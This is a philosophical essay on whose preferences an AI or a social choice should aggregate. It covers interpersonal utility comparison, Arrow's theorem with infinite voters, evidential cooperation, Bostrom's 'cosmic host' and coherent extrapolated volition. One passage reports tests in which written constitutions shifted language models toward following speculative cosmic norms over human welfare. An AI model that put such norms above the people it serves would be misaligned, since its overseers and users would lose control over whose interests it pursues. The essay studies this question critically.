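Some utility functions have no finite range. A mind might value every additional paperclip as much as the last, without limit. We can't rescale its utilities so that the best outcome is worth 1, because it has no best outcome. The standard deviation may not be finite either. The definition of a mind doesn't rule out unbounded preferences, though in a finite group of people we could perhaps treat them as a mistake or an idealisation.

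Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord distinguish several purposes a scale might serve. It might describe how strongly different people really prefer things, or it might be a fair way to reach a decision, whether or not there is any fact about who cares more. If the scale is only a fair procedure, the result is what a group should do if it has agreed on that procedure, not a preference that minds on the whole already had.

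### Imagining being someone else

People often seem to know that something matters more to one person than to another. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, give the example of someone who donates $5 to provide a child with a mosquito net and loses far less than the child can expect to gain. Range normalisation can't explain this, because it doesn't take into account what either life is like. Sevilla (2009), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence between mind and brain*, imagines two people who are each in their most preferred circumstances, though one of them is depressed. The zero-one rule implies that they are equally well off.

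Harsanyi suggested that we compare people using *extended preferences*, which are preferences about who to be as well as what to have. In Greaves and Lederman's example, Makena prefers meat to fish and Laurence prefers fish to meat. We can't tell from these preferences who cares more. But Makena may also have a preference between eating fish as herself, with her own tastes, and eating meat as Laurence, with his. Someone who ranked all such alternatives, and lotteries over them, would have a utility function that put both people on one scale.

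Harsanyi thought that everyone fundamentally has the same extended preferences. Greaves and Lederman think such preferences make sense but deny that everyone shares them, even when fully informed and rational. If Makena and Laurence rank the alternatives differently, we have to combine their extended preferences, which raises the original problem again. Greaves and Lederman conclude that any version of the approach will fail to respect people's preferences about their own lives, leave a great many comparisons undecided, or make strange assumptions about how preferences determine what is good for someone.

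Sevilla objects that extended preferences presuppose perfect sympathy with other people, and so assume we already know what their minds are like. He would rather compare brain states, because he thinks people with the same type of evaluative attitude have the same type of brain state. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng also defends comparisons between people, drawing on Francis Edgeworth's idea of a just perceivable increment of happiness. The smallest increase each person can notice provides a common unit if it counts equally for everyone.

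Both proposals are more promising for humans than for minds in general. Human brains are similar enough that comparing their states isn't hopeless, but the reversed planner may have neither a brain nor any happiness. Imagining being the reversed planner, with its own preferences, doesn't help much either, because it is unclear what you would be imagining apart from a scoring rule whose unit is arbitrary. If Davidson is right that we can ascribe preferences only to creatures largely like ourselves, comparisons may be easier for those creatures, but he gives us no way to compare the rest.

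### Infinitely many members

Harsanyi's theorem assumes a finite group, and infinite groups create a problem for adding up welfare even when everyone's welfare is already on the same scale. Suppose the members of an infinite population are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In one state of the world, every fourth person has a welfare of 1, and in another, every second person does, with everyone else at 0 in both. Adding doesn't distinguish the states, because both totals are infinite.

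The second state seems better, since persons 2, 6, 10 and so on gain and nobody loses. It is better under the Pareto principle, the rule that a change is an improvement if it is better for some people and worse for nobody.

But we can turn one state into the other by relabelling people. Person 4 gets the label 2, person 8 gets the label 4, person 12 gets the label 6, and so on. Everyone else has a welfare of 0, and there are infinitely many of them, so they can take the labels 1, 3, 5 and so on. The first state now has exactly the same pattern as the second. If we are fully impartial, we should care about the pattern, not who occupies which place in it, so the two states must be equally good. We therefore have to give up either full impartiality or the Pareto principle.

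A common response is to require impartiality only when finitely many people change places. This avoids the conflict, but means that some relabellings can affect the ranking. Litak (2018), in *Infinite Populations, Choice and Determinacy*, reports that the economist Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved that a ranking that deals fairly with infinitely many generations exists, but William Zame later showed that no such ranking can be defined explicitly.

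We could also compare the proportions of people who are well off, a quarter in one case and a half in the other. This is natural if the list has a meaningful order, such as order of birth. Possible minds have no such order, so the proportions would again depend on how we list them.

### Arrow's theorem and invisible dictators

Perhaps we could avoid problems of scale by using only the order in which each member ranks the outcomes. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that this leads to a different difficulty. Eastaugh (2023), in *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics*, states the result for rules that turn any combination of individual rankings into one group ranking. Arrow required three things:

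- If every voter strictly prefers X to Y, the group does too.
- The group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how voters rank X against Y.
- There is no dictator, meaning a voter whose strict preferences the group always follows.

If there are finitely many voters and at least three alternatives, no rule meets all three conditions. Majority voting fails because it can produce a cycle instead of a ranking, as it does when three voters rank the alternatives ABC, BCA and CAB. Harsanyi's weighted sums don't meet the second condition, because a change in how strongly Ada prefers X to Y can change the group's ranking even if no voter's ranking changes.

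In 1970 Peter Fishburn showed that the three conditions are compatible if there are infinitely many voters. In *Arrow's theorem, many agents, and invisible dictators* (1972), Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann explained why allowing infinitely many voters doesn't help much. A set of voters is *decisive* if the group strictly prefers X to Y whenever everyone in the set does, whatever the others prefer. Kirman and Sondermann proved that if a rule meets Arrow's first two conditions, its decisive sets form a structure called an ultrafilter, so if we split a decisive set into two parts, exactly one of them is decisive.

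With eight voters, this produces a dictator after three splits. The first condition makes the whole group decisive. If we split the group into two sets of four, one of them is decisive. Splitting that set gives a decisive pair, and splitting the pair gives a single decisive voter.

With infinitely many voters, the splitting never has to end with one person. Either the even-numbered voters or the odd-numbered voters are decisive. If the even-numbered ones are, then either the multiples of 4 or the remaining even numbers are decisive, and so on. After ten splits, the decisive set contains only one in every 1,024 voters, but it can overrule all the others. Litak explains that Kirman and Sondermann treated the voters as a continuum and found that arbitrarily small groups could dictate the result. They also showed that one can add ideal points to the set of voters, and that such a point then acts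 as an "invisible dictator".

Litak thinks that infinite populations are useful in economics only if they teach us something about large finite ones, and that Fishburn's result doesn't. Litak also objects that the result relies on the axiom of choice, which can be used to prove that an object exists without showing how to construct it. This objection is weaker for some infinite societies. Mihara, in *Arrow's Theorem, countably many agents, and more visible invisible dictators*, gives a concrete example of a rule that meets Arrow's conditions, although computing its results requires an "oracle" that supplies answers no ordinary computer could. Eastaugh shows that if we consider only countably many coalitions and voting patterns, Fishburn's result needs no stronger assumptions than some standard theorems of analysis.

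A more explicit rule would still have tiny decisive sets. If there are countably infinitely many possible minds, as Yampolskiy argues, we therefore avoid Arrow's theorem only in a technical sense. Someone would have to decide whether the even-numbered or the odd-numbered minds are decisive, and the numbering is arbitrary.

### Minds that never exist

Most possible minds will never exist, and it is not obvious that they have preferences to add. We can describe what a paperclip maximiser would want if someone built it, but if nobody does, there is no agent to have those preferences.

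The British philosopher R. M. Hare argued in "Possible People" (1988) that we should consider people who will exist only if we act in a certain way. Someone who is glad to be alive can be glad that her parents had her. If she follows the golden rule and treats others as she is glad her parents treated her, she has some reason to have a child who would also be glad to be alive. Hare thought the interests of others, including other possible children, could outweigh this reason.

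The Canadian philosopher Jan Narveson took the opposite view, that we should make people happy but have no duty to create more people just because they would be happy. On this view, if a couple decides against having a child, nobody misses out, because there is no child to be disappointed. Reasons to have children must therefore come from the effects on people who exist anyway.

This seems right about happy children but is harder to accept in other cases. Suppose a couple knows that any child they conceive would have a short life full of pain. If we count only people who will exist whatever the couple does, the child's pain doesn't count. If we count everyone who will *in fact* exist, the pain counts only if they have the child, so there is a case against having the child only if they go on to do so. Parfit raised a related problem. If a woman conceives now, she will have a child with a disability,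 and if she waits two months, she will have a different child without the disability. Most people think she should wait, but conceiving now makes neither child worse off than that child would otherwise have been.

Hare's view deals more easily with these cases because it counts the children on both sides of the choice. But it also makes adding more complicated, because the zero of each utility function now matters. Adding 10 to everyone's utility raises the total of every outcome by the same amount only when membership is fixed. For example, two people with a utility of 5 each have a higher total than three people with 3 each, 10 to 9. If we add 10 to everyone's utility, the three people have the higher total, 39 to 30. We therefore need to know at what level a life adds nothing to the total, and preferences among outcomes in which the person exists don't settle this.

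We also have to choose between the total and the average. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord mention a change that halves average well-being and quadruples the population. Total utilitarians think we are required to make this change because it doubles total well-being, while average utilitarians think it would be wrong.

Hare's argument is about people whom someone could bring into existence, a much smaller group than all possible minds. If we could build a paperclip maximiser, his argument might give us some reason to consider what it would want. It gives us no such reason for a mind that nobody will ever be able to create, because nobody could do it a favour by creating it. We could still include that mind's hypothetical preferences in a sum, but then we would have to include those of its reversal too.

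## Limiting the group to agents who can cooperate

Unlike a mind that nobody will ever create, a mind too far away for us ever to meet exists and has preferences. A large enough universe contains a great many of these distant minds. They can't help us or find out whether we helped them, so their preferences seem irrelevant to what we should do. But some decision theorists argue that our own goals can give us a reason to help those that make decisions in much the same way as we do.

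### Superrationality

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter named this idea *superrationality* in 1983. Oesterheld adapts one of his examples. Twenty people who can't communicate receive the same letter. Anyone who replies "C" (for cooperate) gives each of the other nineteen $2, and anyone who replies "D" (for defect) gets $5. They all care only about their own money. Whatever the others do, a person gets $5 more by replying D. But each person gets $38 if everyone replies C and only $5 if everyone replies D.

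If the twenty are exact copies of one person in identical surroundings, they will all send the same reply, so each will get either $5 or $38, and C is the better choice. Hofstadter thought this also held for people who merely knew that they were all rational, because good reasoning that leads one of them to C will lead the others there too. He compared the decision to dividing 507 by 13, where schoolchildren work out the answer rather than choose it.

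Not everyone accepts this. *Causal* decision theory evaluates an action by what it causes. One person's reply has no effect on anyone else's, so the theory recommends D. *Evidential* decision theory also counts what an action indicates about the rest of the world. Replying C is evidence that similar people will do the same, so the theory recommends C if they are similar enough. According to Oesterheld, most philosophers seem to favour causal decision theory, but he finds the arguments against it much more convincing.

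Our own choice matters less as evidence of what others will choose when we have better evidence. In one of Oesterheld's variations, a postal worker who predicts replies almost perfectly tells you that eighteen of the other nineteen people will defect. Your own reply then gives you almost no further evidence about theirs. Oesterheld thinks we usually know too much about other people on Earth for superrationality to matter in our dealings with them, so he applies it to agents we can't observe.

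### How similar the agents have to be

Suppose that each of two agents can either keep a reward worth $c$ or give it up so that the other gets a benefit worth $b$. Let $P(C \mid C)$ be the probability that the other agent cooperates if we do, and $P(C \mid D)$ the probability that it cooperates if we don't. Cooperating has an expected value of $P(C \mid C)\,b$ for us, and defecting has an expected value of $P(C \mid D)\,b + c$. We should therefore cooperate if

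$$b > \frac{c}{P(C \mid C) - P(C \mid D)}$$

If the other agent always does what we do, the denominator is 1 and the benefit only has to exceed the cost. If the other agent cooperates with probability 0.8 when we cooperate and 0.2 when we defect, the benefit must exceed five thirds of the cost. For example, with a cost of 3 and a benefit of 5, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 5 = 4 and defecting is worth 0.2 × 5 + 3 = 4, so we would be indifferent. If our cooperating only raises the probability that the other agent cooperates from 50% to 51%, the benefit must be more than 100 times the cost.

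An agent's decisions are presumably only weakly correlated with those of distant aliens, but there may be many such aliens. Oesterheld imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. She can reduce it slightly further, which is worth 1 to her, or create a happy and inventive society, which is worth 100 to agents elsewhere with other values. One of those agents might care mostly about art and live in a world full of both art and suffering, where it could easily relieve the suffering. If the two reason alike, each one's decision to help is evidence that the other will help too. Later writers call this kind of cooperation *evidential cooperation in large worlds*, or ECL.

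He points out that if a billion agents each become 1% more likely to cooperate when we do, we can expect 10 million more cooperators. To see how much of their help reaches our values, suppose that each value system has 10,000 adherents, and that each cooperator gives up $c$ of what it values to produce $b$ for another value system picked at random. If we cooperate, we can expect about 100 more of our fellow adherents to give up $c$, and about 100 more agents with other values to help ours. Counting our own sacrifice, our values gain about $100b$ and lose about $101c$, so $b$ only has to exceed $c$ by about 1% for cooperation to be worthwhile. A large universe can therefore make up for weak correlations, as long as our choice is as good evidence about agents who don't share our values as it is about those who do.

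### Who belongs to the group

The agents we help don't need to be the ones who help us. Oesterheld imagines a long line of people, each of whom can either give the next person $5 or keep $2. Nobody can repay the person before them. But if they think alike and don't know their positions, someone who gives $5 has evidence that the person before them did the same. Similarly, a powerful civilisation that could itself be at the mercy of a stronger one might have a reason to spare a weaker one.

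This can fail if people know their positions. The first person in line has nobody before her and so no reason to give. The second can work this out, so he has no reason to give either, and the same reasoning applies to everyone after him. Oesterheld thinks people can avoid this if they commit to giving before they learn their positions.

He excludes agents who don't cooperate superrationally at all. We lose nothing by excluding them, because every superrational cooperator knows that the rule won't affect her, so we have no reason to fear that other cooperators will exclude us. Narrower rules are riskier. If a man called Dennis adopts the rule "Cooperate, unless your name is Dennis", he has evidence that a woman called Dana is making an exception for herself. Likewise, if we look for reasons to help only agents whose values suit us, we should expect others to look for reasons to leave us out.

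So even this attempt to take account of minds everywhere is limited to a peer group. Its members share a way of making decisions, though they may have very different values and no common ancestor. Oesterheld gives the example of twenty sadists who play Hofstadter's game, with hours to torture someone as the prize. If they think sufficiently alike, each should cooperate, since that gets all of them more hours. The group could therefore include the coherent Caligula and exclude a kind person who accepts causal decision theory.

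Thinking alike isn't enough for membership, however. Oesterheld lists five further conditions:

1. The agent cares about the state of the world, and not only about its own actions or state of mind.
2. It cares about what happens in distant regions where other cooperators may live.
3. Others can learn its values in enough detail to act on them.
4. Others have the power to promote those values.
5. Everyone does better under a compromise than if each agent pursued only its own values.

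Someone who cares only about her own pleasure fails the first condition, and someone whose concern ends at the edge of her galaxy fails the second. Oesterheld also imagines aliens who care only about their own species, which couldn't exist under our laws of physics, so we can't help them however well we understand them. We would struggle to help a civilisation of brilliant mathematicians who want only new theorems, since they would probably have already proved any theorem we could offer.

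Two rulers illustrate the last condition. Each has a hundred tons of steel, but one wants only paperclips and the other wants only staples. Every ton that one ruler uses for the other's benefit is a ton less for her own goal, so neither gains from a compromise. The reversed planner and the original planner are in the same position, because whatever helps one harms the other. Each planner could still cooperate with agents that want something else.

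The conditions do guarantee some shared preferences, such as caring about distant regions, but only by excluding every mind that lacks them.

### What the cooperators would pursue

If everyone in the group made small trades but still favoured their own values, they would miss some opportunities to help each other. Oesterheld therefore argues that they should all maximise the same weighted sum of their utility functions, as in Harsanyi's theorem. He would set the weights so that everyone can expect to gain equally from the compromise.

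This differs from giving everyone equal weight. In Oesterheld's example, a millionaire and a beggar with different preferences consider pooling their resources. If their preferences counted equally, the millionaire would spend half her fortune on what the beggar wants and get little in return, so she would have no reason to take part. Oesterheld suggests that each value system's gains might have to be proportional to the resources it contributes. The sum therefore results from a bargain, and a value system with few resources could have little influence on it even if a huge number of minds held it.

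To carry out the bargain, we also need to know what the others want. Oesterheld claims only that we can get at least weak evidence of this, mainly through evolutionary psychology and the study of cultural evolution. For example, if natural selection tends to make social animals care about their offspring and repay kindness, we might expect many evolved aliens to do so too. But we have seen evolution produce a technological civilisation only once, and the cooperators may be unusual members of their species, or machines built to pursue other goals.

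Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile, meaning that a small mistake about them could lead to an almost worthless future. In his example, a mind knows everything about human values except that humans get bored, so it repeats one perfect experience forever. Similar mistakes about what aliens value could make our help worthless to them.

Oesterheld thinks this overstates the problem, since a repetitive but happy world is still much better than one full of suffering. He also notes that we don't have to help any particular species. If the values of evolved agents fill a compact region of the space of possible values, a small mistake only means that we help different agents from the ones we had in mind, whereas if they form tiny clusters with empty space between them, we could end up helping nobody. He suspects that values on any one planet do cluster around religions, nations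 and political camps, but partly by historical accident. In a large enough universe, different histories elsewhere would have produced values that fill many of the gaps.

This is plausible for variations on human values, but it doesn't show how common those variations are among the cooperators. Even in a universe that contains every variation, we could easily spend our effort on values that hardly anyone holds.

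### Are the correlations strong enough?

One objection is that our choices might be evidence only about what near-copies of ourselves choose. Near-copies mostly want what we want, so we would gain little from trading with them. Oesterheld replies that agents with very different values can use the same decision theory, as the orthogonality thesis would suggest. He gives the example of Yudkowsky and the writer Brian Tomasik, who both reject purely causal reasoning although their values differ considerably.

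This makes it likely that our choices are *some* evidence about agents with other values, but the calculation above also required that evidence to be as strong as it is for agents who share our values. Suppose our choice shifts the behaviour of our fellow adherents by two percentage points and everyone else's by one. By cooperating, we gain $100b$ and lose about $201c$, so the benefit has to be about twice the cost. If the ratio between the two shifts is a hundred to one, the benefit has to be about a hundred times the cost, and adding more agents to the universe doesn't help. There is no agreed method for estimating this ratio, and Oesterheld himself says we have no general account of how the decisions of different agents correlate.

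Some agents could also be disposed to do the opposite of what we do. He doesn't expect many, because evolution would be unlikely to favour them. A group can also contain only a limited amount of negative correlation. If Ada always does the opposite of Ben, and Ben always does the opposite of Carol, then Ada and Carol always do the same thing.

Oesterheld's formal model of the compromise has a finite set of players, but he acknowledges that most theories of a multiverse imply infinitely many agents and that this brings complications. If infinitely many agents would cooperate whatever we did, our cooperation can't raise their number. We could instead ask whether it raises the *proportion* that cooperate, which requires a meaningful order in which to count them. Counting outwards from Earth gives such an order within ordinary space, but not for universes that have no distance from one another.

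### Bostrom's cosmic host

*AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024), a draft paper in outline form, selects a group by its power. This group is the *cosmic host*, the entity or set of entities whose preferences and agreements dominate in the cosmos as a whole. Its members might include galaxy-spanning civilisations, superintelligent machines, gods, or the creators of a simulation we live in. Bostrom thinks such a host probably exists, since there are several independent ways it could. For example, an infinite universe would presumably contain infinitely many advanced civilisations.

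He suggests that the host may have norms, much as nations have laws of war, and that we would have prudential and moral reasons to respect them. The prudential reason is that the host might treat us based on how we behave. One of his analogies for the moral reason is a shared sleeping compartment on a train. If the other passengers all want the window open, you may have a reason to leave it open even if you are strong enough to close it. He concludes that if we build a superintelligence, we should make it a "good cosmic citizen" that cooperates with the host and doesn't insist on human norms at all costs.

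The host excludes almost everyone, including us at present. Its members are peers of one another, and we are more like newcomers to their country. A superintelligence can respect "the preferences of the host" only if the members' preferences agree enough to be described together. Bostrom recognises that they might not. He describes hosts ranging from those whose members are in conflict to those that are fully unified, and mentions two ways a host could become more unified. Its members might come to want similar things as they develop, or they might coordinate by predicting one another's choices, as in Oesterheld's argument. Even enemies could favour a common norm, as two countries at war might both want a powerful arbitrator to stop the fighting.

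But agreement on a norm against fighting would leave most questions about what the host wants unanswered. Bostrom also doesn't say how much each member's preferences count. He lists possibilities such as one vote per person, per civilisation or per joule of energy, and says we shouldn't insist on whichever seems fairest to us. These rules could produce very different norms, so we would need to know which one the host uses to work out what it prefers.

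### A critique and some tests on language models

*What can we say about the cosmic host?* (2026) breaks Bostrom's case into a ladder of five assumptions, each of which depends on the ones before it:

1. Some form of rationality is a useful guide to how superintelligences and aliens behave.
2. At least some advanced civilisations can coordinate on a very large scale.
3. They have stable preferences about the cosmos as a whole.
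4. Some of those preferences bind us morally, or give us prudential reasons to comply.
5. A superintelligence could find out what those preferences are.

If each assumption had a 70% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all five are true would be about 17%. The critique also distinguishes norms that arise from direct contact, from bargaining over influence, and from reasoning about agents one never meets. Direct contact might produce rules only about borders, where each side can check what the other is doing. Reasoning about distant agents could cover more, but only among minds similar enough to predict each other. And if one civilisation is strong enough to impose its wishes with almost no effort, the others are submitting to it rather than following a shared norm.

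A follow-up post by the same author, *ECL-pilled models write constitutions for ASI* (2026), describes tests of whether written instructions can make language models defer to a cosmic host. The author started with 37 principles based on an early "constitution" that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its models. Language models playing six ethical delegates proposed amendments to each principle. The delegates included a Kantian, a consequentialist and one for the cosmic host, according to the project's website, *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*. The amendments were then combined into one document that assumed either a 10% or a 90% probability that the host exists.

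The author then gave various models 30 scenarios based on science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myths. In each one, the model chose whether to prioritise human welfare, prioritise reducing suffering, or follow cosmic norms. Without a constitution, Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose the cosmic option 18% of the time. This rate rose to 35% with the 90% constitution and fell by 15 percentage points with the 10% constitution. With the 90% constitution, the rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 changed by only three points, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 chose the cosmic option less often.

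The models may just have been responding to talk of aliens and simulations. To check this, the author wrote another constitution without these but with the same advice to choose policies that similar agents could all adopt. Gemini 3 Pro's cosmic choices rose by 25 points, more than with the original version, which is some evidence that the reasoning about cooperation affected its answers. But the new constitution also left out an instruction to prioritise preventing severe suffering, which could explain the result instead, since that instruction had moved several models away from the cosmic option in at least one scenario.

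Most of the results come from three runs of the 30 scenarios, or 90 answers per condition, so a shift of three points amounts to about three answers. Language models also wrote the scenarios, and the author changed only the models' instructions, not their training. The author proposes testing the models with a scrambled constitution that looks similar but contains no coherent reasoning about decisions. If Gemini moved just as far towards the cosmic option after reading it, its earlier shifts would probably have little to do with decision theory. None of the tests could show what a cosmic host prefers, since the models have no more evidence than we do about whether one exists.

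## Whose preferences an AI system should serve

People who build AI systems have to decide whose preferences those systems will serve, even if they never discuss it. They cannot consult a cosmic host to settle the question. Suppose a self-driving car learns how fast to drive by watching its passengers. They like to get home quickly, so the car learns to drive fast and uses more energy, which is worse for almost everyone outside the car. The passengers are the car's reference population, whether or not its designers thought of them that way.

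Korinek and Balwit (*Aligned with Whom?*, 2022) would call this car *directly* aligned because it pursues its operators' goals. A *socially* aligned system pursues the goals of society and takes into account the welfare of everyone it affects. In one of their examples, Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network for as long as possible. The system does what he wants, and he leaves it running after he learns that it makes users more politically polarised.

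Social alignment seems like the better aim, but it requires deciding who belongs to society. Korinek and Balwit would include everyone a system affects "to the extent that society views this as desirable". This is circular, because society's view depends on whose views are counted.

### Standing, measurement and aggregation

The car is based on an example from Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*. Baum considers AI systems that act on the combined ethical views of a group, and argues that their designers face three questions:

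- Standing: whose views count?
- Measurement: how do we find out what those views are?
- Aggregation: how do we combine them?

Even when everyone agrees about standing, how preferences are measured can change the result. Baum describes an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learns from her driving will speed, while one that asks her how people should drive will save energy. Both methods are easy to build, and each has some claim to reveal what she really thinks. He also cites a review of 41 studies of how people value future gains and losses, which found discount rates from −6% to infinity. Someone with a negative rate cares more about later gains than earlier ones, while someone with an infinite rate doesn't care about later gains at all. Baum attributes part of this range to what researchers asked about, such as money or health, but much of it to their methods.

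Baum argues that designers can't hand these three questions over and "let the AI figure it out", because an AI that asks people who should count has to start by asking somebody. In the United States, for example, women first got the vote when men voted to give it to them. Designers might want to leave the questions to the AI because they think it unfair to impose their own ethics on everyone else, or because they don't want to think about ethics. If they aggregate people's views, they may impose less of their own ethics, but they still impose some.

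A designer who gives an AI a fixed ethical theory faces similar questions. A utilitarian has to decide whether to count the welfare of future people, just as the designer of a vote has to decide whether to count their views. Baum thinks such decisions can matter more than whether the AI aggregates views in the first place. They are also easy to make without noticing. As Baum and Slavkovik, in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, point out, alignment methods often rely on social aggregation only implicitly. (This is Kevin Baum, not Seth Baum.)

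### The boundary problem in democracy

Political theorists have a similar difficulty with democracy. The British lawyer Ivor Jennings wrote in 1956 that the people cannot decide until someone decides who the people are. In 1983 the American political scientist Frederick Whelan named this the *boundary problem*.

Whelan objected to the idea that the people a decision affects should make it. Before they can vote, someone has to decide whom the issue affects. By the same principle, the people that earlier decision affects should make it, but then someone has to decide who those people are, and so on without end. Whelan concluded that democratic theory can't settle its own boundaries.

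One response, from the economist Joseph Schumpeter, was to let every people define itself. The political scientist Robert Dahl objected that Britain would then arguably have been a democracy by the end of the eighteenth century, when only one adult in twenty could vote (reported in Song 2012, *The boundary problem in democratic theory*).

Existing borders are not a much better general rule. Arrhenius (2004), in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, imagines that the US government plans a nuclear test and holds a referendum on where to carry it out. Fallout from a test in the Nevada desert would harm Americans, while the wind would carry fallout from a test near the border into Mexico. Americans vote for the border, and there is nothing undemocratic about the result if only citizens of the state that acts should have a say.

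Arrhenius thinks Whelan's regress can be avoided. Whom a decision affects depends on its consequences and on people's interests, so we can investigate this without another vote. Democrats don't have to think that a vote determines whose interests are at stake, just as utilitarians don't think that a calculation of well-being determines what well-being *is*. He also observes that including everybody is an obvious way to end the regress.

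The philosopher Robert Goodin reached a similarly broad conclusion in 2007. Who a decision actually affects depends on what the voters choose, which depends on who can vote. Suppose a town votes on whether to dam a river. If the farmers downstream can't vote, the town builds the dam and they lose their water. If they can vote, they defeat the plan, so the decision doesn't affect them and they had no right to take part. Goodin would therefore include everyone whom any possible decision might affect. As Song notes, this implies that virtually everyone in the world should have a vote.

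Song prefers to limit the electorate to the people of a state. She thinks democracy requires political equality, which is easier to achieve among people who feel enough solidarity to listen to one another and moderate their demands. This is a reasonable case for national elections, but it is harder to apply to an AI that affects people in many countries, for the same reason that Mexicans would object to the nuclear test.

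It is also much less clear who "everybody" includes with powerful AI than in an ordinary election. A decision about what to build might affect animals, people born centuries from now, and minds that will exist only if somebody builds them. Arrhenius may be right that we can discover whose interests are at stake, but we first need a theory of what has interests. If people disagree about whether cows or computer programs do, designers can't stay neutral, because leaving them out is also a decision.

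### Every living human

*Coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV), which Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, is a plan for an AI powerful enough to reshape the world. The AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better, and act where those wishes agree. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to start from the wishes of humankind, partly for reasons of fairness. In a passage Baum quotes, he writes that the programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else". He also wanted to avoid giving people a reason to fight over the AI's initial design.

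CEV leaves the designer with difficult choices about measurement. Yudkowsky wanted to extrapolate what people would want if they "had grown up farther together", rather than what each would conclude alone. Baum is less sure that groups reason better, because they are prone to groupthink and favouritism, and because people working mostly alone wrote much of the best moral philosophy. Long reflection can also lead to conclusions that few people would welcome. The philosopher David Benatar, for example, argues that it is wrong to have children, which implies that humanity should die out.

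The more serious complaint about standing is that CEV's boundary seems arbitrary. If writing the code doesn't entitle programmers to a larger vote, it is hard to see why belonging to one species, or being born before a certain date, should entitle someone to a vote at all. Future people may greatly outnumber the living. Baum also mentions *posthumans*, people whom technology has changed so much that they are no longer quite human. In one poll, a majority of Americans opposed a range of technologies for enhancing people. An AI that counts only the preferences of present humans might therefore prevent posthumans from existing, even if they would have been glad to be alive.

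A defender of CEV can reply that living humans are only the starting point. If people would care about animals and future generations after enough reflection, the AI will protect them too. But the AI would then count an animal's suffering only to the extent that people care about it. Suppose a farming practice benefits each of 100 people by 1 unit and harms each of 1,000 hens by 1 unit, on some common scale. If the hens have standing, the total is 100 − 1,000 = −900, so the practice should end. If only people have standing and 20 of them dislike the practice by 3 units each, the total is 100 − 60 = 40, so it should continue. If 40 people dislike it that much, the total is 100 − 120 = −20, so it should end.

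This may be less of a problem for CEV than for an ordinary poll, since the AI is supposed to act on the concerns people *would* have after reflection. But we don't know whether reflection would make most people care about hens. If it wouldn't, a defender of CEV has to say either that the hens don't matter or that the AI will treat them badly.

Some people would also make the group smaller. Baum asks whether to include serial killers, and notes that ideas about who is mad or unfit have changed greatly over time. Societies usually don't let children vote, but about a quarter of humanity is under 15. CEV has an advantage here because it would be based on what children would want if they understood more, not on what they want now.

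### Every sentient being

In 2023 the philosopher Adrià Moret proposed a *sentientist* version of CEV, which would directly count the interests of all sentient beings, including animals and any digital minds that can feel. He was especially concerned that a superintelligent AI might cause suffering on an astronomical scale to beings it had no direct reason to protect. He argued that counting their interests directly would make this much less likely, and that this is a very strong reason to prefer his version, although other advantages and disadvantages also matter.

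It is hard to know what extrapolating a cow's wishes would involve. A cow can't tell us in words what it wants. We can observe its behaviour and scan its brain, but Baum points out that interpreting the results requires sweeping assumptions, because we don't know what it is like to be a cow. A cow that knew more would presumably want to avoid the slaughterhouse. But a cow that could compare agricultural policies would have a very different mind from any real cow, and its opinions might depend mostly on how we had imagined improving it.

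The original CEV already has this problem with human babies, who have no opinion on most questions either. With a baby, we can at least consider the adult it is likely to become. For a cow, we could appoint a proxy who tries to judge what is good for it from its need for food, company and freedom from pain. This is easier than extrapolation, but the result depends on who the proxy is.

There are risks in both excluding and including animals' preferences. Baum imagines robots that manage livestock and learn only from the people who run the farm. They might treat the animals worse than today's farmhands, who sometimes feel sorry for them. Robots that also learned from the animals might find cheap ways to reduce their suffering, but they might also produce less food or set the animals free.

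Another risk is that more numerous species could outweigh humans. There are several times as many chickens as people, and vastly more insects. If insects are sentient and each one counts as much as a person, human preferences would hardly affect the total. We could give simpler minds less weight, but Baum notes that anyone who does this because humans are more cognitively sophisticated should also accept that a superintelligent AI counts for more than a human.

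### What a benevolent person owes a paperclip maximiser

An even broader proposal is to count the preferences of every agent that has them, whether or not it feels anything. This can seem respectful. Suppose a friend asks you to give the money you would have spent on her birthday dinner to a library she never visits. If you take her to dinner anyway, you may be doing something good for her, but you are ignoring what she wants. One way to avoid this sort of paternalism is to help everyone get what they want by their own standards, but this seems to mean helping the paperclip maximiser too, which is a problem for the proposal.

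Whether a kind person would help the maximiser probably depends on what it is like. If it is conscious and longs for paperclips, she might make it a few, just as she might save bottle tops for a neighbour who collects them. If it is an automated factory that turns steel into paperclips and feels nothing, she probably won't sympathise with it, even though it ranks every outcome as the conscious maximiser does. This suggests that she cares about feelings, or about preferences only in beings that have feelings, which brings us back to the sentientist proposal.

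Someone who thinks that having preferences is enough to give a system a claim on our help has to say which systems have them. We can describe a thermostat as preferring 20 degrees, or a company as preferring higher profits. These descriptions may help us predict what will happen, but it would be strange if a convenient description gave a thermostat a claim on our help.

Large numbers are a problem even if all the agents are conscious. Suppose a great many maximisers in a distant galaxy want more paperclips on Earth, but will never find out whether we make them. We could use some steel for either a hospital or paperclips. With enough maximisers, the sum of preferences favours paperclips. If we replace them with sadists who want someone on Earth to be in pain, the sum could favour torture. Most people would refuse in both cases. But anyone who refuses is using her own values to decide whose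 preferences to satisfy, which the proposal was meant to avoid.

This seems unavoidable, but she may still owe the maximiser something. She can keep her promises to it, respect its property and trade with it without sharing its goal. Agents with very different aims often benefit from such rules, as in Oesterheld's argument for cooperation. But this kind of argument is weakest where the other side has nothing to offer and no power to retaliate. Cows are in that position, so cooperation can't replace benevolence.

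### Minds that can be copied

Digital minds cause difficulties even for people who agree about which kinds of mind should count, because anyone with enough computers could make more of them. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue that mass-produced digital minds could have enormous claims to resources and influence. They think ignoring those claims could be a moral catastrophe, but respecting them naively could be disastrous for humanity.

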